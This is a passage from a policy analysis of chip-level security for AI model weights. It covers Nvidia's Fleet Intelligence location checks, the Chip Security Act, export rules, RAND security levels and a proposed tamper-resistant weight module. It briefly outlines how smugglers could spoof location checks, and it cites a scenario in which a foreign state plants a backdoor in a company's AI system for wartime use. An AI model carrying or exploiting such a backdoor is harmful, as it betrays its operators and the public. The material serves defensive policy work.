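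Nvidia objected publicly that August, writing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* quotes another Nvidia statement: "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

Nvidia also had enough influence to defeat a provision that would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling abroad. Lawmakers from both parties backed it in 2025, but Congress removed it from the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Nvidia led the lobbying against it with support from the White House, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

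In December 2025 Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence, optional software marketed for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program reads GPU data without changing anything and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also attest that they are genuine. Nvidia estimates a chip's location partly from how long messages take to cross the network.

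The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, remembers Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this account depends on the memory of one supporter of the bill. But Nvidia had already launched software that estimates location, which makes the association's claim hard to accept.

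Later in 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence software to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* links this step to smuggling through the region. American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of hardware. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing.

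The pressure increased sharply in November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November in a scandal involving his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. In between, the Commerce Department introduced a new rule on remote access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* notes that Huang was due to face questions from House committees the next day.

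On 3 December, Nvidia chief Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that he blamed a complicated supply chain. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

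Shortly before that hearing, the committee's chairman gave the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the next annual defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

### How much a location check proves

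Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a message from a Singapore server. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

Critics of the bill say that proxies, private networks and artificial delays could still defeat such location checks, especially if the smuggler works with a state that controls the network. Extra delay alone would not make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. But a proxy computer in Singapore could answer for the missing chip if the answer comes from ordinary software on the server, or if somebody has copied the chip's signing key.

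CSIS notes that the original bill did not specify how to verify a chip's location if an attacker had broken its TEE, as the TEE.fail researchers did on Intel and AMD processors. A location check that could withstand attack by a state therefore needs a tamper-resistant root of trust, which is also one of the features that protect model weights. Export control gives governments their own reason to want this part of a state-grade chip. Fleet Intelligence doesn't provide a tamper-resistant root of trust, because it runs on chips that Nvidia has already designed.

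Nvidia gave no start date for its requirement and did not explain how the location checks would work in an audit. It has not disclosed any penalties for neoclouds that fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the number Nvidia sells in a year.

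### Why Nvidia gave way

About sixteen months passed between Nvidia's public refusal and its requirement for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia did not, strictly speaking, break its word, because customers install Fleet Intelligence openly, so it is not a secret tracking device, and the program cannot switch a chip off. Nvidia has not agreed to kill switches, and Cotton's bill avoided requiring them.

The change was also cheap. CSIS estimates that Nvidia could add location checks with a firmware update costing under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 servers costing $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $12.5 million in less than half an hour. The software needs no extra chip area and doesn't delay launches, whereas losing permission to export could cost Nvidia billions.

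This makes the case a weak test of whether pressure could produce tamper protection for the compute cores, which would need new packaging and research at a cost nobody has measured. The pending law, the investigations and the scandal also came close together, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the change. When Nvidia set up a board committee on export controls during Huang's absence, Alex Jacquez of the think tank Groundwork Collaborative asked how much of it was "theater". Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang* quotes him as saying that this was still to be determined.

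Only the vendors know how much chip area a security feature would take up or how long it would delay a launch. If, as Foster's account suggests, an industry body can call a feature potentially infeasible while one of its members privately says it is possible, lawmakers need independent technical advice before they accept similar objections to state-grade features.

### What existing rules ask of chips

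A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any, and no location check can prevent this. The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, addresses this problem. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other listed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100s.

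The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some US-owned buyers. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has stopped shipments to the first four. Stopping these shipments is a much larger commercial concession than Fleet Intelligence. But the rule requires licences, records and checks on customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and it does not require any change to the chip.

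The same rule ended an earlier attempt to protect model weights by formally rescinding most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export controls on certain weights. The Diffusion Rule had also set baseline security duties for approved data-centre operators, to start in January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025). The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

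US rules for cloud services that hold classified data treat foreign states as adversaries. The cloud company must meet these rules, mainly by using separate facilities, cleared staff and isolated networks. An ordinary commercial GPU can run inside such a facility, so the rules give Nvidia little reason to make its GPUs tamper-resistant.

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, includes two provisions on AI security. One directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cyber security standards for the AI it buys, with priority for the most capable systems. These standards would bind contractors that develop or host AI. The other calls for National Security Agency guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, which companies do not have to follow. Neither provision directly requires a chip vendor to change a product, though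 contractors might pass the new standards on to their chip suppliers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act directly binds the makers of most products that connect to a device or network. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 they must also build in security that matches the risks and fix flaws after sale. Processors with security functions face closer checks, but the act does not require any processor to withstand attacks by a state with physical access to it. The act also probably does not cover a chip such as Google's TPU when Google uses it only in its own data centres and never sells it.

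The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets security commitments for the AI developers that sign it. Its measures for protecting unreleased weights include confidential computing with attested hardware, where appropriate. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders, non-state outside attackers and any other attackers they expect. An earlier draft had used RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The code could therefore increase demand for the confidential computing that Nvidia already sells, but it doesn't commit developers to the protection that SL5 requires.

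Nvidia and Google signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

| Rule or agreement | Are state attackers in scope? | Does the duty fall on chip vendors? |
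|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, not yet law in early December 2026 | Partly, since a state may help smugglers | Possibly, as exporters, but only for location or inventory checks |
| Remote-access rule, in force | Yes, as users of computing power rather than thieves of weights | Yes, as exporters, but not for chip features |
| Classified-cloud rules, in force | Yes | No, on cloud companies |
| Defence act for fiscal 2026 | Yes in the guidance, and probably in the standards | No, on AI contractors |
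| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties from December 2027 | Not specifically | Yes, for products they sell in the EU |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Only if the developer expects them | No, on AI developers |
| White House accord, voluntary | Not specifically | Nvidia and Google signed, but for company controls |

None of these rules requires a chip vendor to protect weights from a state that has physical access to the machine, so the lack of such hardware so far is not evidence that a binding requirement would fail.

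### Governments as customers

Governments can also influence vendors by buying chips, but the Pentagon has had little success with this in recent decades. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) explains that developing a modern chip can cost up to a billion dollars, so the maker must be able to sell a very large number to justify it. Even raising defence purchases from 10,000 units to 100,000 would not be enough.

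The Pentagon is a small buyer of chips, and its Trusted Foundry programme did not change how the leading manufacturers worked. Because the department insisted on special security, the programme approved particular factories to make sensitive chips, which kept the department away from those manufacturers. By around 2018 the most advanced process at the approved factories was 90 nanometres, many generations behind commercial AI chips. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2020 called for new supply-chain security standards for chips, and by 2024 the department was three years behind schedule.

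Nvidia doesn't publish the US government's share of its sales, but it is probably a few percent. Nvidia (2025) announced seven new systems for the Argonne and Los Alamos national laboratories, the largest of which, Solstice, is due to have 100,000 Blackwell GPUs. At an assumed $40,000 each, those GPUs would be worth $4 billion, about 1% of a year's data-centre sales at the mid-2026 rate, and federal agencies buy other systems too. Agencies that rent GPUs from a cloud company have even less direct influence on the chip's design than those that buy them.

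All governments together are a bigger customer. In August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief forecast more than $20 billion of "sovereign AI" revenue for the fiscal year, which turned out to be about a tenth of the company's total revenue. That category includes national telecoms companies and other businesses as well as governments. If these buyers agreed on a security requirement, they would have about as much purchasing power as one of Nvidia's largest direct customers. But they are spread across many countries, and some would worry about American spying.

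When a government buys standard Nvidia systems for Los Alamos, where scientists design nuclear weapons, it also signals to the vendor that guards and isolated networks are enough protection.

The US government has much more power over chip designers as a regulator than as a customer. It may account for only a few percent of Nvidia's sales, but its export rules can stop sales to whole countries, as the halted shipments to Southeast Asia show. So far, though, it has used this power to control where chips go and who uses them.

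### The cost to trust abroad

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had claimed that the chips could reveal their location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had back doors. The United States had lifted its restriction on H20 sales only weeks before.

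CSIS uses this dispute to argue that even harmless mandatory features could drive away foreign customers. It expects European and Israeli chipmakers to present themselves as neutral alternatives. It also cites the Clipper chip and notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered buying American F-35 fighters, partly because of worries about US control through software.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it covers only data-centre chips, collects no user data and does not slow the chips down. The original draft also barred features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. Nvidia now has little revenue left to lose in China. It made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, and has told investors to expect nothing more.

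The risk in other countries is harder to dismiss, but CSIS gives no figure for lost sales of AI chips. During a shortage, a cloud company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia has few other places to buy a comparable accelerator. Lost trust could matter more once Chinese chips improve. If outsiders could verify that the American government held no key or override, tamper protection would be easier to defend to foreign buyers than a location check, because it protects the owner of the data.

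### The risk of minimal compliance

A legal requirement can also lead companies to do only the minimum it requires. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the text that the House committee passed in March, which would let the Commerce Department accept software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the passages she quotes clearly allow these measures. A data centre that knew when the auditors were coming could move chips back in time to be counted.

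The committee's text also gave the department up to a year to impose the first requirement, twice as long as Cotton's version allowed, and limited that requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That wording rules out anything that needs new chip hardware. If Congress keeps the wording, Nvidia may be able to meet the first requirement with Fleet Intelligence or on-site audits.

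One reason for this caution is that major design changes take two to three years from concept to validation, according to CSIS, so a law with a short deadline can require only what already exists. The Commerce Department could still choose the strictest of the permitted methods. The bill also directs the department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That study could lead to stronger hardware requirements, although Congress has not promised them.

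Flexible rules also matter for the most secure sites. Some data centres deliberately have no internet connection, so their chips cannot respond to a location check. RAND's SL5 calls for storing weights on an isolated network, and a rule that forced every server to contact Nvidia would give attackers a new way in. A surprise inspection would be safer than tracking software for those sites.

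## Expert assessments and proposals for requirements or subsidies

Many specialists in AI security doubt that companies will reach SL5 without government help. Their published assessments are only indirect evidence about chips, because they address the protection of AI models as a whole rather than what Nvidia or AMD will build.

### How a panel of experts ranked the priorities

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the most important work on AI security. They work at the AI security company Irregular, RAND and five other organisations, none of them a chip vendor. The researchers interviewed five senior specialists and drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) then met to add ideas and score each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated how hard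 each project would be.

After the team merged overlapping projects, a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first, confidential computing fourth, public-private partnerships for security investment sixth, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" eighth.

The order of these three projects means little. The researchers converted marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so one top mark counts as much as ten marks of 4. The averages were 42.7 for confidential computing, 38.5 for partnerships and 35.5 for the weight module. Participants could skip projects, and these averages are consistent with four top marks for each project, from 11, 12 and 13 scorers respectively. In that case, one more 5 in place of a 4 would have raised the weight module from eighth place to fifth. The panel clearly thought hardware protection was important,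 but it was too small to support many other conclusions.

The team estimated a project's cost-effectiveness by dividing its importance by the effort it needs, then by one plus the number of existing efforts. Confidential computing scored 0.02 and the weight module 0.03, compared with 2.29 for an online library of security resources. Even an important project can score low if it is very hard or many groups already work on it. Nobody asked the panel whether chip vendors would build the hardware without government help.

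### Why the authors expect the market to fall short

The claim about the market comes from the specialists who wrote the chapters, not from the vote. They write that "market forces do not adequately incentivize" protection at the level national security needs. In their view, each extra layer of security costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society. They support this argument from external harm with reasoning rather than spending figures.

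Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, made a similar case in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). He gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a company's AI system for use in wartime. The backdoor does not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little commercial reason to look for it. He adds that labs spending heavily on security fall behind rivals that do not.

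Anthropic now reasons similarly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company once promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place, but now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic benefits from a looser promise, but its change of policy is still evidence that competition limits what one lab will do alone.

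Gekker and colleagues are more optimistic about ordinary confidential computing. They report that enterprise and government customers increasingly demand it, and that some early customers will not buy without it. This fits what vendors have sold so far, which is isolation from the cloud operator with no promise of resistance to physical attack.

They also estimate how long each security level would take:

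- SL3: about one year, with private investment
- SL4: two to three years, with private investment
- SL5: at least five years, with active support from national security agencies

These figures have no published calculation behind them. The SL4 estimate is surprisingly optimistic about hardware, because that level requires resistance to physical attack, which Nvidia, AMD and Intel all leave out. If the estimate is right, either vendors will add this resistance within about three years without government help, or labs will reach SL4 partly by other means.

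Some of the authors could profit from their recommendations. Two of them co-founded Irregular and own shares in it, and the company's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Irregular, which wrote the confidential-inference paper with Anthropic under its former name, Pattern Labs, sells security testing, assessment and audits to AI labs and governments. According to the disclosure, partnerships, auditing and new standards could expand its market. Another author co-founded a start-up that sells monitoring tools for AI agents.

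RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them whether the method could favour the conflicted authors. The conflict matters most for the advice on audits and partnerships. It matters less for the weight module, which Irregular does not sell, though a demanding hardware standard would still create work for security assessors.

### The SL5 Task Force and its deadline

The earlier comparison of products used draft chip requirements from the SL5 Task Force, which has a technical track of about 100 people and a separate group of senior executives. Thiergart and colleagues list OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA) among the contributors. Chip providers also took part, but the list of names, which was unfinished when the draft came out, includes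 nobody from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. The contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

The Task Force and the 2026 agenda share contributors. Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo of Irregular, and Google DeepMind's former security chief Vijay Bolina, wrote part of the agenda and contributed to the draft. The same small community produced much of the expert case for government help, so counting the documents that agree overstates the number of independent judgements.

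The Task Force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, meaning that they could switch to it within six months. Counting from 2026, the agenda's estimates put SL4 in those years and SL5 in 2031 or later. The SL5 dates differ partly because being able to switch is easier than already operating at that level, and partly because the Task Force's date is a goal while the agenda's is an estimate. Counting five years from RAND's 2024 report would give 2029, but only if the investment RAND asked for had begun at once.

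The Task Force's leaders do not expect the goal to be met by default. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, predicts that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research. Thiergart (2025), the group's co-lead, informally estimated in a conference talk, *Security*, that most frontier labs were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. She thought the effort was "probably about three years late".

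*Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says that even gaining the option to protect some models against states could take years. A reason it gives is that large numbers of untrusted people use the models every day, which chips cannot change.

The Task Force warns that buyers who approach a chip vendor late cannot influence its plans, so labs would need a vendor to commit to a new feature almost immediately to have it by the end of 2029.

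### The secure weight module

A secure weight module would store a model's weights and do all calculations with them inside one tamper-resistant device. Today's TEEs depend on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues propose removing most of these components. The module would have no operating system, no hypervisor and no general-purpose instructions. Outsiders could send it a prompt and receive an answer, but it would have no command for copying the weights.

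A hardware security module protects a bank's keys in much the same way, but a weight module needs something close to a full GPU inside the sealed enclosure. Gekker and colleagues describe the main parts:

- A special accelerator that performs only the operations needed to answer prompts.
- Separate areas of on-chip memory, one for the weights and another for inputs and results, joined only by fixed connections.
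- An independent monitor that checks every operation and raises a fault if one is invalid.
- An enclosure that detects intrusion, erases its secrets and resists electromagnetic and power analysis.
- An interface that limits how much each answer reveals, for instance by returning only the likeliest next tokens instead of the probabilities of all of them.

Because the design is restricted, engineers might be able to prove its critical security properties mathematically, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors. The authors suggest aiming for a performance loss below 10%. They expect the accelerator, not the security features, to be the main limit on speed.

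The module would still leave gaps. No enclosure prevents distillation, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its answers. The proposed accelerator also cannot train models, so a lab would need other protection for the weights it is still developing. The authors also think the vendor may be the wrong party to hold the keys that prove a module is genuine.

Gekker and colleagues quote an estimate that tamper resistance against states would take "18 months to 4 years of development from leading firms". They cite a 2023 book chapter, which is weak support for a forecast about AI hardware. If that work started at the end of 2026, it would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030. The table combines this range with the two to three years needed for a chip design.

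| Schedule | Earliest chip | Latest chip |
|---|---|---|
| Research and chip design run in parallel | End of 2028 | End of 2030 |
| Chip design starts after the research succeeds | Mid-2030 | End of 2033 |

Only the parallel schedule could meet the Task Force's date, but it would require a vendor to plan a product around technology that might not be ready. Vendors have good reason to avoid that risk to their launch date.

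A separate module avoids that problem for Nvidia's main products, since a late module would not delay the ordinary GPUs. But the development cost would be spread over far fewer units. If a new chip costs $1 billion to develop, the upper end of the National Academies' estimate, and labs buy 30,000 modules, the development cost is about $33,000 per module, which is most of the price of another GPU. To avoid being cancelled like the VAX security kernel, a module would probably need a government or a group of labs to promise purchases before work began.

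### What each policy would change

Most policies affect one or two terms of the vendor's decision rule: the extra price per chip (p), the extra chips sold (E), the engineering cost (F) or the cost of delay (D).

| Policy | Effect on the vendor's calculation | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Lower F, and D if the technology arrives ready to use | Taxpayers |
| Guaranteed purchases | Raise p on the chips covered | Taxpayers |
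| Required security level for AI developers | Raises p, because labs need the feature | Labs and their customers |
| Direct rules on chips | Put the profit on every covered chip at risk if the feature is missing | Vendors and all buyers |
| Export licences that depend on security | Raise E by the sales the licence allows | Vendors and foreign buyers |
| Liability | Raises p if labs are liable, or adds expected damages if vendors are | Whoever the law makes responsible |

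Research grants help most where nobody yet knows how to build the protection. Nevo wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund hardware that resists physical and side-channel attacks, and to keep funding it until engineers have tested it in realistic conditions. He also wants the government to share its own anti-tamper technology, some of which it has withheld from industry as too sensitive. Sharing could save years and cost little, but intelligence agencies may refuse.

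The money from a grant would matter little to Nvidia, because engineering costs little relative to its profits, and a grant would not reduce the chip area a feature takes up. A vendor could accept the research and still leave the feature out. Proven technology is worth more to Nvidia than the money, because it makes a late launch less likely.

Guaranteed purchases go further because they reward a finished product. Suppose a government promised to buy 100,000 accelerators and pay $10,000 extra for each. That $1 billion premium would cover the hypothetical $300 million engineering bill. But if the vendor built the feature into every chip and it took up 1% of scarce silicon, the vendor would lose about $2.7 billion of gross profit a year, so other customers would have to pay more too. Once the shortage ended, the extra manufacturing would cost at most $0.8 billion a year, and the premium would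 roughly cover both that and the engineering.

Nevo proposes government-owned SL5 data centres that would cost "tens of billions", starting with small pilots that run only finished models. Such a project could buy enough chips to influence vendors. If it spent half of a $20 billion budget on accelerators at an assumed $40,000 each, it would buy 250,000, more than three months of Vera Rubin production at 72,000 a month. But it might buy standard chips and rely on the building for security, as the national laboratories do now.

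Purchase commitments also have to last. Gekker and colleagues warn that elections and changing budgets threaten programmes lasting five years or more. They note that American public-private partnerships often run for over 20 years, which suits buildings far better than chips that Nvidia replaces every year. The obvious precedent for failure is that agencies waived their own Orange Book requirements.

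Requiring AI developers to meet a security level would reduce their fear of falling behind, since rivals would have to spend as well. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting baseline rules for all labs or making permission to deploy a model depend on its security level. Thiergart suggests rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. The labs would bear most of the cost, including the training output lost to encryption between chips.

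This policy might not change any chip, because a lab could meet the required level with guards and isolated networks. It is also hard to enforce at SL5, the highest level. Gekker and colleagues write that no commercial testing service can fully imitate a top-priority state operation, so an ordinary auditor could not confirm that a lab had reached SL5. Nevo proposes quarterly test attacks by the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA, using unpublished software flaws and physical break-ins. Few labs outside the United States would agree to this.

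Direct rules on chips are the most certain way to put a particular feature into every product, but they make every buyer pay for it, including those that states have no reason to target. The price increase could be modest, at about 1% for a feature that takes up 1% of scarce silicon. The main danger is a rule that vendors can satisfy cheaply, as the House committee's text of the Chip Security Act shows.

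Export licences that depend on security features would cost the government little and would suit chips sold abroad. They would put less pressure on vendors during a shortage, when a vendor that loses a foreign sale can usually sell the chip to somebody else, so E stays small. A vendor could also add the feature only to an export version, much as Nvidia designed less powerful chips for China, and the chips that hold American labs' weights would then be no safer.

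Export policy also changes faster than vendors can design chips. The government gave up on enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, so a vendor would be unwise to start a three-year design just to meet a licence condition.

Liability makes developers pay directly for harm to other people that they would otherwise ignore when deciding how much to spend on security. In the earlier Gordon–Loeb illustration, a developer that had to bear most of the loss would spend about eight times as much on protection. Liability requires no public funding, but insurers would charge for the risk, and small developers might be unable to afford the premiums.

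Victims would struggle to bring a case because a state that steals weights hides the theft, and years later nobody may be able to show which lab or machine the weights came from. A company also cannot pay out more than it is worth, which limits the deterrent for the largest disasters. Chip vendors could point to documents that exclude physical attacks from what their products protect against. Gekker and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that follow verified best practice. This would encourage audits but also give companies a reason to do no more than accepted practice requires.

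Political support for such measures may be lacking. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports a three-round survey of 24 American experts in early 2025. The experts had limited optimism about whether most of the 11 kinds of measure were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical over the rounds. The survey covered catastrophic harm in general, not chip security.

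### The case for leaving chips to buyers and vendors

The Task Force's plan for chips depends on purchasing power rather than legislation. Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to include the security features in purchase contracts as functional requirements. The draft says government involvement may become necessary, but its clearest example is vetting staff, which private companies cannot do thoroughly enough.

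If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all requested the same security features, each would worry less about paying for something its rivals got free. They would have more influence if the hyperscalers that buy most of the chips joined them. A voluntary agreement could also take effect sooner than a law from Congress and cover chips from several vendors. Competition law might complicate a joint demand, and the labs have announced no joint order. Their security chiefs have helped to write the requirements, but a draft standard doesn't guarantee a vendor any sales.

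Guarded facilities could replace some chip features. The draft calls for networks with no outside connection, shielded racks, two people present for access to the most sensitive areas, and a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At a hypothetical limit of one megabit per second, copying three terabytes of weights would take about nine months, even for an attacker who had defeated every other protection.

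This protection requires people to carry transfers above the limit on encrypted storage devices, which Thiergart and colleagues admit could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart said in her talk that it was an open question whether a lab could serve customers at all under SL5. A lab's secure building also can't protect weights that run on a customer's premises. The draft calls for tamper-resistant accelerators as well as guarded buildings, so the buildings aren't meant to be a full substitute for secure chips.

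Mandatory designs could also become outdated. Gekker and colleagues note that FIPS 140-3, the latest version of the US standard for hardware security modules, was not written with state attackers in mind. A law passed soon might well adopt it because vendors and test laboratories already know it. Vendors could then claim compliance with a standard too weak to stop state attackers. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* recommends institutions that update standards as the technology changes, and rules that do not lock "today's industry structure into law". OpenAI has an interest in light regulation, but the concern about outdated standards does not depend on that.

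*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that favours a public-private partnership, acknowledges that government involvement also brings risks. An obvious one is distrust among foreign customers, which is already a concern with location checks.

Chip vendors have mostly objected to cost, as Intel did over memory protection, or to kill switches and back doors, as Nvidia did. Tamper protection requires neither a kill switch nor a back door. Nvidia has not commented publicly on tamper protection for compute cores, so outsiders cannot tell whether it considers the feature too expensive, too difficult or unwanted.

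*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends that governments avoid overregulation now while building the ability to regulate well later. Nevo and the Task Force apply the same idea to security, proposing to develop the tools first and decide later whether to deploy them.

Waiting is less attractive for chips than for the other parts of SL5. A government can prepare rules and train inspectors without imposing anything, and a lab can plan a secure building before it needs one. But a vendor that wants the option of switching on memory protection or tamper detection in 2029 has to build the circuits and sensors into the chip beforehand. Leaving the feature off avoids the loss of speed, but not the engineering and silicon costs or any delay to the chip. Somebody therefore has to pay for most of the option years before anyone decides whether to use it.
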